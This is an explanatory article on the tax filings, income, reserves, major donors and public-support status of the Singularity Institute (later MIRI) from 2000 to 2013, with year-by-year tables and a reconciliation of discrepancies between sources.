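# Finances, fundraising and staffing of the Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2013

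## The Institute and the records of its money

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (the Institute, or in many sources SIAI or SI) was a small American charity that at first aimed to build AI more capable than people and later worked mainly on making such AI safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000, and it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in early 2013. Donations funded it, along with ticket sales and sponsorship for an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in its later years. Its income did not approach a million dollars a year until around 2011. American charities file a yearly public return with the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), so outsiders can trace most of the Institute's money from its first months to its change of name.

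### From Georgia to California

Yudkowsky and two other founders incorporated the Institute in Georgia on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki. Issa Rice began the timeline, which gives sources for most of its entries. Yudkowsky was then twenty and had been writing about superhuman AI since his teens. The Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) describes the other two founders as internet entrepreneurs.

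The Institute received tax-exempt status about eight months later. In *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (2001), Yudkowsky told a mailing list on 8 April that the Institute was now a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. American donors could therefore deduct their gifts from taxable income, and the Institute began taking donations by cheque and PayPal. In a fuller notice that month, Yudkowsky also wrote that the Institute's long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity, the upheaval expected once machines outthink people. It planned to do this by designing and teaching a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve itself until it surpassed its makers.

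Charities must state their purpose on their tax returns, and the Institute's wording changed over time. According to Timelines, its stated purpose from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was its term for AI whose goals stay beneficial as it grows more capable. In 2007 the Institute added supporting outside research and a research community, and in 2010 it added improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology in general. On its current history page, MIRI describes the original goal as speeding up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and says Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem. That account doesn't quite match the early documents, because the stated purpose included the word "Friendly" from the start. MIRI's account does describe a change in how much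 of the research went into alignment.

The Institute began without an executive director. Yudkowsky wrote in April 2003 that it needed one, along with "extremely bright programmers". In March 2004 it appointed Tyler Emerson, whose field was nonprofit management and fundraising. Under Emerson, the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area on 2 February 2005. The first Summit and the first large gifts from Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, also came while Emerson was director.

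Michael Vassar took over as president in early 2009. In MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009) he asked donors, volunteers and would-be researchers to write to him from then on and no longer to Emerson. Vassar had a business degree and came from a music licensing firm. He had also helped to arrange the matching money for the Institute's 2007 fundraising drive, so he knew its donors before he ran it. (The post as it now stands on the website has "MIRI" throughout, four years before that name existed: someone has replaced the old name in the archive, and a reader who goes back to the early posts should expect this.)

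Luke Muehlhauser writes in a comment under Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that he came as an intern in April 2011 and became a research fellow that September, when the Institute also hired Louie Helm as director of development. He was executive director by November. Vassar, who had signed the *Strategic Plan* as president in August, left in 2012 to found a medical research company, but the return for 2014 still lists him as an unpaid director. Yudkowsky held none of these management posts. He signed the 2001 announcement as "Research Fellow", and the *Introducing Myself* post gives him the same title eight years later.

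In December 2012 the Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a teaching organisation that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had co-founded, and agreed to change its own name to avoid confusion between the two. It announced its new name, MIRI, on 30 January 2013. The name was bland partly because, according to the announcement, researchers had told the staff that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or partisan-sounding name. The new website opened with a post on 28 February, which probably explains why sources disagree on the month of the change. Chronologies that follow the announcement give January, while MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page dates the old name "until February 2013".

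### What a return contains

A charity uses Form 990 to report its income, spending, assets and debts for the year, describe its activities, and list its officers' pay. Small charities may instead file Form 990-EZ, which is shorter and less detailed. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the charity-return database of the news organisation ProPublica, the short form is now open to charities with revenue under $200,000 and assets under $500,000, and those with revenue under $50,000 need only notify the IRS that they still exist. For 2001, the IRS excused charities from filing if their gross receipts were normally no more than $25,000. Because the limits have changed, a switch from one form to the other is weak evidence that a charity has grown or shrunk.

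The 2011 return shows how the main terms fit together. Contributions, which are gifts and grants, came to $664,211. Program service revenue is money a charity earns from its own activities, which for the Institute meant almost entirely the Summit. It came to $282,134. With $11 of investment income, total revenue was $946,356. The Institute spent $955,744, which was $9,388 more than it took in.

A charity's net assets are what it owns minus what it owes at the end of the year. At the end of 2011 the Institute owned $439,304 and owed $8,861, so its net assets were $430,443. A surplus should raise net assets, and a deficit should lower them, by the same amount. The Institute's net assets had been $439,831 a year earlier, so they fell by $9,388, which matches its deficit for 2011.

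Ticket money had to cover the conference hall and speakers, while donations given without conditions could go to research, rent or savings. Two years with the same total income may therefore have left the Institute with quite different sums to spend on anything besides a conference.

### Which years survive

In 2024, MIRI's page listed a tax return for every year from 2000. ProPublica has copies of the returns from 2001 onwards, and tables of their figures for 2010 and later. The 2000 return covers only the five months after incorporation, before the Institute announced its tax-exempt status and began taking tax-deductible donations.

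| Year | Form filed | Held by ProPublica |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 990-EZ | nothing |
| 2001 | 990 or 990-EZ | document |
| 2002–2004 | 990-EZ | documents |
| 2005–2007 | 990 | documents |
| 2008 | 990-EZ | document |
| 2009 | 990 | document |
| 2010–2013 | 990 | documents and extracted figures |

The short form for 2008 is a nuisance, because it falls between two years of fuller accounts.

For the years up to 2011, the public record of the Institute's finances consists of what it told the tax authority, and nobody outside the Institute publicly vouched for those figures. The *Strategic Plan* of August 2011 promised a web page with the Forms 990 and "audited financial documents prepared by an independent accountant", but MIRI's list of accountants' reports starts with the year 2012. The reports for 2012 to 2015 are reviews, in which an accountant questions the management and checks that the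 figures are consistent but does not test the underlying records as an auditor would. Full audits start with 2016.

### Brandon Reinhart's examination

The first outsider to work through these filings in public seems to have been Brandon Reinhart. He posted *SIAI – An Examination* in spring 2011 on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky had started in 2009. The video game database RAWG has a *Brandon Reinhart* page for a programmer who worked on *Unreal Tournament* and at Valve. This is probably the same person, since Reinhart mentions experience with games industry conferences. He had no tie to the Institute and had never given it money, but he had pledged enough to send one person to its short rationality course and wanted to know whether to give more. He downloaded the returns for 2002 to 2009 and copied them into a spreadsheet.

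Reinhart wrote that he had expected to find that the Institute and the Summit both lost money, that Yudkowsky earned about $70,000, and that the Institute had a broad base of small donors. "I was off base on all counts," he concluded. The returns showed a surplus in every year but 2008. Yudkowsky earned somewhat more than Reinhart had guessed, and a handful of large donors, Thiel first among them, supplied most of the income. Reinhart also reported that the Summit had turned a profit in 2010. The returns he had read stopped at 2009, and he was still waiting for the next one, so he probably learned this from the people he had talked to at the Institute.

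Reinhart had changed his mind by the end. Near the top he wrote, "I now believe that donating to the SIAI is valuable," and said he could not hide this belief in his writing. He decided to give more than he had pledged, after agreeing on the amount with his wife. In an undated later comment on his LessWrong profile, he wrote "Donation sent" and praised MIRI's output that year, so he was still giving after the Institute took that name.

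Reinhart's arithmetic can be checked, and he looked for errors in the Institute's returns. In the 2004 return he found a closing balance that was wrong by less than five dollars, evidently a slip. The 2006 return opened with $95,105, where the previous year's figures implied $165,284, a gap of $70,179. Reinhart suspected that the Institute had left some program costs out of one part of its 2005 return, since another part put them at about $72,000. That amount is close to the gap but does not match it, so his explanation remains a guess. He also noted that the expected values returned in later filings and that no money was missing. A larger break in the balances, in 2009, was caused by a contractor's theft of $118,803.

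Reinhart's judgments need more caution than his figures. He called the Institute's use of its funds "highly efficient", but a tax return can hardly establish that, because it shows what a charity spent and almost nothing about what the work was worth. One reader commented that he would rather have seen more on whether the spending was useful. Reinhart himself partly conceded the point, writing that "tax documents can only tell us so much" and urging donors to ask what research was under way. He also thought the reserves were too small, since they would not have covered a year of spending at the current rate.

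### Where the figures do not line up

The tax returns cover January to December, but the Institute sometimes published its own totals for March to March. Each of those totals covers ten months of one return and two of the next. The two months matter because the Institute tended to hold its matching challenges, drives in which large donors pledge to equal other people's gifts up to a set sum, around the turn of the year. One ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 and another from 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011. Each falls within a single March-to-March year but is split between two tax returns, so a figure from one series cannot simply replace a missing figure in the other.

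Conference costs are harder to determine. The Institute reported that the 2007 Summit cost $101,577, but Reinhart found that sum spread over several parts of the return, some under program expenses and some under "other". Subtracting the program expenses line from the Summit's income therefore does not give the Summit's profit. Reinhart had the same difficulty tracing spending on the visiting fellows (students and young researchers whom the Institute housed from 2009). He asked the Institute to itemise its program spending in future, though the law did not require it.

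The returns also do not allow a consistent count of staff from year to year. The filings for 2002 to 2005 show Yudkowsky's pay as research grants, and he first appears on a salary in 2006. ProPublica's extract for 2010 shows $201,200 paid to officers and nothing to other employees. Pay for other employees then rises to $27,083 in 2011 and $188,729 in 2012. Hiring may explain part of that increase, but Reinhart's spreadsheet has a separate column for contracts, so payments to contractors would appear there and not under wages. Volunteers and unpaid interns do not appear in the accounts. ProPublica's tables name individual officers and employees only from 2014, after the Institute had become MIRI, so the names and numbers of staff for earlier years have to come from the scanned returns, the Institute's own announcements and people's later recollections.

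## Income, spending and reserves year by year

The Institute had about $32,000 at the end of 2004 and $1.78 million at the end of 2013. More than three quarters of the increase came in 2012 and 2013. Much of the growth in those two years probably came from asset sales and one gift of cryptocurrency, so the totals for those years are a poor guide to the Institute's regular income.

The table gives each calendar year's totals in dollars. A blank cell means that the number is missing from both the text of Reinhart's examination and the figures that ProPublica extracted from the returns, not that it is zero.

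| Year | Total revenue | Contributions | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | | | | | |
| 2001 | | | | | |
| 2002 | | | | surplus | |
| 2003 | | | | surplus | |
| 2004 | | | | surplus | 32,446 |
| 2005 | | | | surplus | 165,284 (but 95,105 at the start of 2006) |
| 2006 | | | | surplus | |
| 2007 | | at least 323,000 | | surplus | |
| 2008 | about 426,000 | | | deficit | |
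| 2009 | about 628,000 | 432,139 | | surplus | 169,602 |
| 2010 | 914,898 | 756,002 | 644,669 | 270,229 | 439,831 |
| 2011 | 946,356 | 664,211 | 955,744 | −9,388 | 430,443 |
| 2012 | 1,633,946 | 1,006,055 | 1,314,099 | 319,847 | 752,290 |
| 2013 | 1,722,383 | 1,329,419 | 702,093 | 1,020,290 | 1,778,189 |

The rows from 2010 on come directly from the returns, and the earlier ones are less complete. Reinhart had no data for 2000 and 2001. For 2002 to 2009 he charted most of the annual totals and wrote out only the few he discussed, though his text says which years ended in surplus. The 2007 figure for contributions is a minimum because it counts only three large gifts.

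The rounded revenue figures for 2008 and 2009 come from people who read the returns and quoted them online. The 2009 figure is consistent with gifts of $432,139 and conference income of $194,686, which total $626,825 and leave about $1,000 for interest and other small items. Subtracting the 2010 surplus of $270,229 from net assets of $439,831 at the end of that year gives net assets of $169,602 at the end of 2009, provided nothing else changed the balance.

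### The first years and the $70,179 gap

The Institute put its 2005 program costs, meaning spending on its charitable work rather than on administration and fundraising, at about $72,000, or $6,000 a month. At that rate, the 2004 savings of $32,446 would have lasted less than five and a half months, even without overheads.

The small error in the 2004 return is in this balance, which is listed as $32,445.76 although the entries add up to $32,450.41. Reinhart gives the error as $4.86, but his own two figures differ by $4.65. The 2005 return opened with the correct balance.

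The mismatch between the 2005 and 2006 returns matters more, because it changes how much the Institute appears to have saved in 2005. The closing balance on the 2005 return implies a surplus of about $132,800, while the opening balance on the 2006 return implies about $62,700. Even on the lower figure, the Institute nearly tripled its savings that year.

Reinhart's guess was that missing program costs could explain why an opening balance was lower than the previous year's closing balance. Suppose the Institute spent $70,000 on a program in 2005 but left it out of its reported expenses. The reported surplus and closing balance would both be $70,000 too high, but the bank balance would already reflect the spending. If the next return was prepared from the actual accounts, its opening balance would be $70,000 lower than the previous closing balance, even though no money had been lost.

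The program costs of about $72,000 are $1,821 more than the gap, a difference that could be due to rounding. The lower balance is the better figure for the end of 2005 because the later returns follow on from it.

### Growth from 2006, and the deficit of 2008

According to Reinhart, gifts began to grow steadily in 2006, when large donors began to give more. The three large gifts of 2007 totaled more than three times the Institute's total assets at the start of 2006.

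In 2008 the Institute spent more than the roughly $426,000 it took in. Reinhart attributed the deficit to spending money left over from 2007, which is plausible because a charity that receives several large gifts in one year will often spend part of them in the next. The size of the deficit is missing, but the Institute must have had less than $288,400 left at the end of 2008. It would have ended 2009 with about $288,400 if a contractor had not taken $118,803, and apart from that loss it ran a surplus that year.

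According to Reinhart, the Institute also spent less in 2009 than in 2008, even though it held a larger Summit and started its visiting fellows program. Revenue rose by about $200,000. On those figures, the Institute should have rebuilt its reserves in 2009, but it ended the year with under $170,000.

The Institute rebuilt its reserves in 2010. Gifts rose by 75 per cent, to $756,002, and the Institute kept about 30 per cent of its income. Net assets grew to more than two and a half times their level at the start of the year.

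In early 2011 the Institute gave lower figures, putting its expenses at about $500,000 a year and its income at $500,000 to $700,000, according to a record of a conversation on the website of Open Philanthropy (2011), a grantmaking organisation. The 2010 return shows expenses of $644,669 and income of $914,898. The Summit may explain much of the difference. If the Institute was leaving out the conference, and the conference cost about what it earned, then $158,891 should be subtracted from both figures in the return. That leaves spending of about $486,000, close to the Institute's estimate, and income of about $756,000, still somewhat above the top of its range. A donor who relied on the Institute's figures would have underestimated how much it could save.

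Spending overtook revenue in 2011, rising by $311,075, or 48 per cent, while revenue rose by only $31,458. Gifts fell by $91,791, but income from the Summit rose by $123,243. The small deficit makes the year's finances look healthier than they were, because the extra ticket money had to cover conference costs first. Pay for officers and other employees accounted for less than two fifths of the extra spending.

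### Two years of large surpluses

Revenue in 2012 was 73 per cent higher than in 2011. Part of the growth came from gifts, which rose by half and passed a million dollars for the first time in the years with exact figures. But a fifth of the revenue, $332,324, came from selling assets, in the year the Institute agreed to sell the Summit. Without that money, the Institute would have had a deficit of $12,477 instead of a surplus of $319,847, and so for the second year running it spent all the income from its ordinary work.

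It is also hard to tell how much of the 2012 money had to do with AI, because the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity that teaches reasoning skills, was still growing inside the Institute that year. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), many gifts and expenses belonged to CFAR and are difficult to separate from the Institute's own.

In 2013 spending fell by $612,006, almost half. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) had told supporters to expect the biggest change since the Summit began. It said the Institute had spent twelve years mostly building a movement, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programs, to gather support and find potential researchers. The Summit now belonged to Singularity University and CFAR was a separate organisation, so the costs of both left the accounts at the same time. The fall in spending therefore does not mean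 that research shrank.

MIRI reported that its funding in 2013 was up by about 75 per cent on the year before, but on its tax returns contributions rose by 32 per cent and total revenue by 5 per cent. MIRI's figures were approximate and counted donations from March to March. They also left out money from tickets and sales, so the loss of Summit revenue did not lower them. MIRI added that some people who had paid for Summit tickets might otherwise have donated, and that some donors who cared mainly about rationality had moved to CFAR as planned.

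MIRI's total for that year, about $1.66 million, included $525,000 in XRP, the digital currency of the Ripple payment network, from Ripple's creator Jed McCaleb. The gift probably falls within the 2013 tax return. The 2014 return shows $512,105 in "other securities" at the end of 2013, which is close to the value of the gift. It also lists only one non-cash gift received during 2014, worth $104,822, which is far too small to be the XRP.

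If that is right, the record 2013 surplus of $1,020,290 falls to $654,484 without the $365,806 from asset sales, and to about $129,000 without the XRP as well. From 2010 to 2013, the Institute's surpluses, less the small deficit of 2011, totaled $1.6 million. Asset sales and the XRP came to $1.22 million over the same period, equal to about three quarters of that total.

### What the Institute sold in 2013

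The 2013 return lists $365,806 in revenue from sales of assets, but its totals do not identify the assets. The amount is a gain, meaning the sale price minus the assets' value on the charity's books. It cannot be the sale price alone, because ProPublica's tables show negative amounts on the same line for some other years, such as −$129,329 for 2014.

Gains on XRP, the cryptocurrency MIRI had received as a gift, cannot be the main explanation. By 27 March 2014, MIRI had raised about $227,000 by selling roughly a quarter of its holding. Even if it had made all those sales before the end of December and the whole price had counted as gain, the total would fall $139,000 short. The actual gain was only about $96,000, because the gift was valued at $525,000 and a quarter of that is about $131,000.

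Reports from the time also suggest that MIRI had sold little of its XRP by the new year. In January 2014, MIRI offered some of the currency to its supporters because it held more than made sense in a diversified portfolio (MIRI 2014, *Want to help MIRI by investing in XRP?*). CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* reported that MIRI would not convert the gift into dollars straight away.

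A later payment for the Summit is a more likely explanation. The Institute reported no asset sales in 2010 or 2011, then two of similar size in the two years on either side of the deal. Singularity University was also buying the Institute's brand and the singularity.org domain, and the Institute did not take its new name until early 2013, so part of the price may have been due when it handed these over. The size of the gain also supports this explanation. A charity that sells donated shares soon after receiving them makes little gain, because it has already recorded them at market value. The Institute had built up the Summit, brand and domain itself, so they would have had almost no value on its books, and nearly the whole price would count as gain.

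The evidence is still circumstantial. Bitcoin could also have produced a gain of this size, since its price rose more than tenfold during 2013, although MIRI's account of the year's fundraising mentions no large gift of bitcoin. The public totals do not show the source of the gain. The most likely place to find it is the accountant's review for 2013, which MIRI lists on its website.

### How long the money would have lasted

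Months of reserve measure how long a charity could keep going if all its income stopped. They equal net assets at the end of a year divided by average monthly spending in the next. The Institute had net assets of $439,831 at the end of 2010 and spent $955,744 in 2011, or $79,645 a month, so it had 5.5 months of reserve at the end of 2010.

| End of | Net assets ($) | Next year's spending ($) | Spending per month ($) | Months of reserve |
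|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 169,602 | 644,669 | 53,722 | 3.2 |
| 2010 | 439,831 | 955,744 | 79,645 | 5.5 |
| 2011 | 430,443 | 1,314,099 | 109,508 | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 752,290 | 702,093 | 58,508 | 12.9 |
| 2013 | 1,778,189 | 947,787 | 78,982 | 22.5 |

At the end of 2010, the Institute had enough money to last more than eight months at that year's rate of spending. The money covered only five and a half months of spending in 2011 because the Institute expanded. Nobody there could have known in December 2010 how much it would spend the next year, so its position will have felt more secure at the time.

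Reinhart had suggested a year's reserves as a reasonable goal, partly so that the Institute could hire good people when the chance came. The Institute passed that mark at the end of 2012, mostly because it was about to become smaller and spend less. At its 2012 rate of spending, its $752,290 would have lasted just under seven months. About three of the nine months that the reserve gained that year came from extra money, and the other six came from lower spending.

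MIRI could not immediately spend all of its reserve at the end of 2013. Cash and savings came to $1,245,066, enough for nearly sixteen months of spending. Most of the rest was $512,105 in "other securities". If these were the XRP, their value could change sharply before MIRI could sell them.

All the balances up to 2013 also depend on the accounting method. According to the 2014 return, the charity kept its books on a cash basis until the end of 2013 and then moved to accrual accounting. On a cash basis, a charity records income when the money arrives and costs when it pays them. On an accrual basis, it records both when they fall due. For example, the Institute's payroll company paid Yudkowsky's January 2010 salary early, in 2009, so the cost went into the 2009 return instead of the 2010 one.

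The winter fundraising drives had a larger effect because, as MIRI notes, some of the gifts did not arrive until February. A pledge made in December and paid in January added nothing to the first year's closing balance. When the charity changed its accounting method, it had to make a one-off upward adjustment of $663,840, spread over four years from 2014. That is more than a third of its recorded net assets at the end of 2013, which suggests that the cash figures substantially understated its position. The return does not break the adjustment down by year, so it cannot be used to correct the earlier balances.

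Net assets rose by $2,000 more than the surplus in 2012 and by $5,609 more in 2013. The 2014 return also has a gap between the two figures, and there the charity listed the causes. One was $14,316 recovered in a settlement over a loss, which the charity added directly to net assets without counting it as revenue. Earlier repayments recorded in the same way would explain the 2012 and 2013 gaps, but the totals for those years are not enough to confirm this.

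## Who gave the money, and the tax rule on large donors

A few large donors supplied much of the Institute's money throughout its history. The founders supported it at first, Peter Thiel began giving by 2006, and by 2013 a wider group of people together gave more than he did. Relying on so few people was risky because any of them could stop giving. It also created a tax problem, because a charity that gets too much of its support from large donors can lose its status as a public charity.

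### From the founders to a wider group

Brian and Sabine Atkins, two of the three founders, backed the Institute when it ran on tens of thousands of dollars a year. Reinhart gives no amounts for them in *SIAI*, but notes that, according to the tax returns, no "public funds" went into the research grants that served as Yudkowsky's pay until 2005, because he was also an officer. If "public funds" meant gifts from the general public, a private backer probably covered his pay, and the Atkinses are the obvious candidates.

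Thiel was giving by 2006, though Reinhart learned of that year's gift from the Institute, not from a tax return. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Public copies of tax returns normally leave out donors' names, but Reinhart could name these three because the Institute's 2009 return listed its major gifts from several earlier years. Myers (2009), in the Forbes article *Machine Intelligence*, reported that Thiel had given more than $100,000, which was true but too low, as his 2007 gift alone exceeded that amount.

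In December 2010, the Institute thanked Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, the head of a mobile software startup, for backing that winter's matching challenge. Tallinn's endorsement also mattered to the Institute. In February 2011, its staff spoke to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. According to Karnofsky's notes, he told them that few impressive people explicitly endorsed the Institute's mission. They named Thiel and Tallinn as their two biggest endorsers, and said that Tallinn had spent several days around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas and had found nobody. Karnofsky replied that a conversation with Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind.

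Some donors also had formal roles. Evans was the board's unpaid chair by 2014, according to that year's return, and CoinDesk listed Thiel among MIRI's advisers in January 2014.

### How much the largest donors gave

Breakdowns by donor exist for only three periods, each from a different kind of source. Reinhart took the 2007 figures from a tax return, the Institute's staff gave estimates in conversation for the year to February 2011, and MIRI compiled the 2013 and 2014 figures from its donor database.

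| Period | All gifts | Largest donor | Largest donor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | at least $323,000 | Thiel, $125,000 | 39% or less |
| Year to February 2011 | $500,000–700,000 | Thiel, $250,000 | 36–50% |
| March 2013 to February 2014 | $1,659,000 | McCaleb, $525,000 | 32% |

The total for 2007 counts only the three large gifts, so Thiel's share of all donations that year was lower than 39 per cent. Reinhart wrote that these gifts made up most of what donors gave that year. If "most" means more than half, Thiel's share was at least 19 per cent.

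The estimate for the year to February 2011 probably makes the Institute look more dependent on Thiel than it was. His $250,000 was 33 per cent of the $756,002 in contributions on the 2010 return. Even so, it was almost as large as the 2010 surplus of $270,229, so without it the Institute would have saved very little that year. Amy Willey, the Institute's chief operating officer, told Karnofsky by email that receipts for 2010 would be higher than for 2009 and that she could think of more large donations. The Institute also told Reinhart that 2010 looked like its best year for both the number of donors and the amount given.

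In the year from March 2013, MIRI received $525,000 in XRP from Jed McCaleb, $250,000 from Thiel and $100,000 from Tallinn. Those three gifts made up 53 per cent of the total. Other individuals gave $690,000, including matching gifts from employers. Most of the remainder was $89,000 in donated goods or services from Investling. MIRI had begun applying for grants in late 2013 but had not yet received any, apart from Google's grants to charities, which it did not count.

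The largest donor's share was therefore about a third in both 2010 and 2013, but the amount from everyone else had grown. The $690,000 from other individuals was close to the top of the range that the Institute had reported for its entire income three years earlier. Thiel again gave $250,000, but without McCaleb's gift that would have been only 22 per cent of the total. By then the Institute could have survived losing Thiel far more easily. Not all of its other donors were people of modest means, since at least 35 or so had given more than $3,000 each.

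MIRI's 2026 list of donors who have given at least $500,000 since 2000 includes the Thiel Foundation, Tallinn, McCaleb and Evans, but not Zahra or Cartmell. McCaleb's XRP donation alone met the threshold, and Thiel's gifts in the three periods total $625,000. The known gifts from Tallinn and Evans fall well short, so much of their money must have come at other times. The list also includes Loren Merritt, a developer of video software, and Richard Schwall, the founder of a group called Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens. It doesn't date their gifts, so it is unclear whether either gave before 2014.

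### McCaleb's gift of XRP

McCaleb founded the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox before creating Ripple. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, told CoinDesk that he wrote to McCaleb in late 2013 for advice on accepting XRP. McCaleb answered that he had been thinking of giving some to MIRI. Muehlhauser had not known that McCaleb was interested in MIRI's research.

MIRI valued the gift at $525,000 using the exchange rate at the time of the donation, which made it the largest single donation MIRI had ever received. MIRI acknowledged that the gift's real value was hard to know. XRP traded at about two cents in January 2014, so the gift was some 25 million units, and a seller of that many cannot count on getting the quoted price for all of them. Besides selling some of the XRP to supporters, MIRI planned to convert part of it into dollars and bitcoin and keep a large part as an investment. It expected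 the gift and its latest fundraiser together to pay for the beginnings of a full-time research team.

The price of XRP rose sharply soon after the donation, so MIRI's early sales brought in more than expected from the value at the time of the gift. By late March 2014 it had sold about a quarter of the XRP for about $227,000, around 73 per cent more than that share had been worth when McCaleb gave it. To raise $525,000 altogether, MIRI needed another $298,000 from the rest, which it could get even if the price fell to about three quarters of its level at the time of the gift. MIRI thought it "quite plausible" that it would eventually raise the full amount or more.

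The 2014 return, which the charity-data site Civic Intelligence reproduces, suggests the luck may not have lasted. The line for "other securities", which probably included the XRP, fell from $512,105 to $13,996 during the year. MIRI also sold securities with a recorded cost of $1,000,929 for $871,600, a loss of $129,329. That cost is about twice the value of the XRP, so MIRI must have sold other investments too. The return does not show which of them lost money.

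### The public support test

The tax code divides charities like the Institute into public charities, which draw on a broad base of support, and private foundations, which typically depend on one person, family or company. A public charity that fails the public support test becomes a private foundation. Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025) explains that it stays tax-exempt but can no longer tell its donors that it is a public charity. Its donors can often deduct less of what they give. A foundation such as Thiel's would also have to monitor how the charity spent its grants, which it doesn't have to do for grants to a public charity.

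The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* describes two versions of the test, both covering a five-year period. Under the first, at least a third of a charity's support must come from contributions by the general public. Under the second, more than a third must come from such contributions together with income from the charity's own activities, and no more than a third may come from investments and unrelated business. Conference ticket sales can therefore help a charity pass the second version, but they are excluded from the calculation in the first.

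The Institute used the first version. For a charity with rich supporters, its most important feature is that each donor's giving counts as public support only up to 2 per cent of the charity's total support over the five years. Everything the donor gives still counts towards total support. A charity with one donor would therefore have public support of 2 per cent, and a charity whose donors all gave more than the cap would need seventeen of them to reach a third.

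A charity with less than a third public support can still qualify if it has more than 10 per cent and shows from its wider circumstances that the public usually provides a sizeable share of its income. It has to explain its case in writing on Schedule A, the part of the return that contains the test. It may also try the second version of the test. If it fails that too, it must file as a private foundation, according to the IRS's *2008 Schedule A (Form 990 or 990-EZ) Instructions* (2008).

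Suppose a charity receives $700,000 a year in gifts, roughly the Institute's average for 2010 and 2011, and has no other support. Over five years it receives $3.5 million, so the cap is $70,000 per donor. One donor gives $250,000 a year, or $1.25 million in all. The test counts $70,000 of this as public support and excludes the other $1.18 million. If everyone else stays below the cap, public support is $2.32 million, or 66 per cent of the total. A single donor on Thiel's scale would not have put a charity of the Institute's size at risk of failing the test.

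Now suppose two more donors each give $150,000 a year, while total gifts stay the same. Smaller donors then provide only $750,000 over the five years. Each of the three large donors adds $70,000, which brings public support to $960,000, or 27 per cent. The charity fails the one-third test and has to rely on the fallback.

The Institute could bring its public support back to a third by raising about $285,000 more in small gifts over the five years, or $57,000 a year. Without those gifts, it would have to turn away about $756,000 from its large donors. The amounts differ because small gifts count in full as public support. For every extra dollar in small gifts, a charity at the threshold can accept at least two more dollars from donors who are already above the cap.

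### Was the Institute short of public support?

During a 2011 fundraising drive, a commenter writing on the Institute's behalf told supporters that it was running short of public support. The commenter said small donations mattered because they allowed the Institute to accept more from its major supporters. The reasoning was sound, although the commenter gave the test period as four years, which was the rule before 2008.

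It is harder to tell how serious the shortage was. The known figures for 2007, 2009, 2010 and 2011 add up to about $2.18 million in gifts, which would put the cap at about $43,500. The known gifts from Thiel, Zahra and Cartmell exceed the cap by about $440,000, or 20 per cent of all gifts. To fall below a third, the Institute would have needed about another million dollars above the cap from gifts these sources do not list. Thiel, Tallinn, Evans and others may have given much of that. But a million dollars would be nearly half of all the gifts counted, and including the missing 2008 gifts would raise the amount needed. The comment was therefore more likely a warning that the margin was shrinking than a sign that the Institute was about to fail the test.

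By 2013 MIRI was passing the test comfortably. On its 2014 return, it ticked the boxes for the first version of the test and the one-third threshold, and reported public support of 58.00 per cent for 2013 and 55.83 per cent for 2014. The 2013 percentage should cover the five years from 2009, including the year of the warning, but the much larger gifts of 2012 and 2013 had more weight in it.

| Calculation on the 2014 return | Amount |
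|---|---|
| Gifts from 2010 to 2014 | $5,333,054 |
| Excluded because it was above the cap | $1,860,446 |
| Public support | $3,472,608 |
| Total support, including investment and other income | $6,219,952 |
| Public support as a share of total support | 55.83% |

The excluded amount also shows how much MIRI depended on large donors over the whole period. The cap, two per cent of total support, is $124,399. McCaleb's gift exceeded it by about $400,000, and Thiel's two known gifts of $250,000 each exceeded it by about $376,000 in total. These two sums make up less than half of the excluded amount. The other $1.08 million came from further gifts by Thiel or from other donors above the cap. Donors above the cap must have given at least $2.1 million in total, or two fifths of all gifts in those five years.

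Some of the entries behind these totals look odd. Gifts for 2013 are listed as $1,617,844, but that year's return listed $1,329,419, and the 2012 figure is also higher than first reported. MIRI had switched to accrual accounting in 2014, so it may have moved some gifts back to the year in which donors promised them. The $1,000,268 of investment income listed for 2012 is stranger, because that year's return listed only $481 of investment income and $332,324 from asset sales.

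If the million dollars is a mistake, it made MIRI appear less publicly supported than it was. Removing it lowers total support to about $5.2 million. This also lowers the cap, so the test would exclude slightly more of each large donor's money. If between two and ten donors gave more than the cap, public support would be between 63 and 66 per cent, and MIRI passes the test with or without the million dollars.

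### Where the donors came from

MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it, and about 35 people answered. Twenty-one had found it through Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he wrote before LessWrong existed. Four more had found it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his fan fiction about a Harry Potter who thinks like a scientist. His writing for a general audience had therefore brought in about seven in ten of the larger donors who replied. This writing was free to read and mostly about how to think clearly, and it seems to have attracted more donors than anything else the Institute did.

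The survey covers only people who were still giving in 2013, so it does not show how the donors of 2007 found the Institute. It also leaves out anyone who gave $3,000 or less. Nearly all the respondents said they gave partly because they thought MIRI's mission was highly important, and about half mentioned its new focus on technical research. MIRI reported that it still had great difficulty winning donors who had not already spent a long time with ideas about rationality, effective altruism or the dangers of AI. It decided to keep looking for donors in the communities interested in those ideas, and to steer newcomers towards those communities before asking for money. This was probably efficient, but it made the growth of the donor base depend on the growth of a few small communities.

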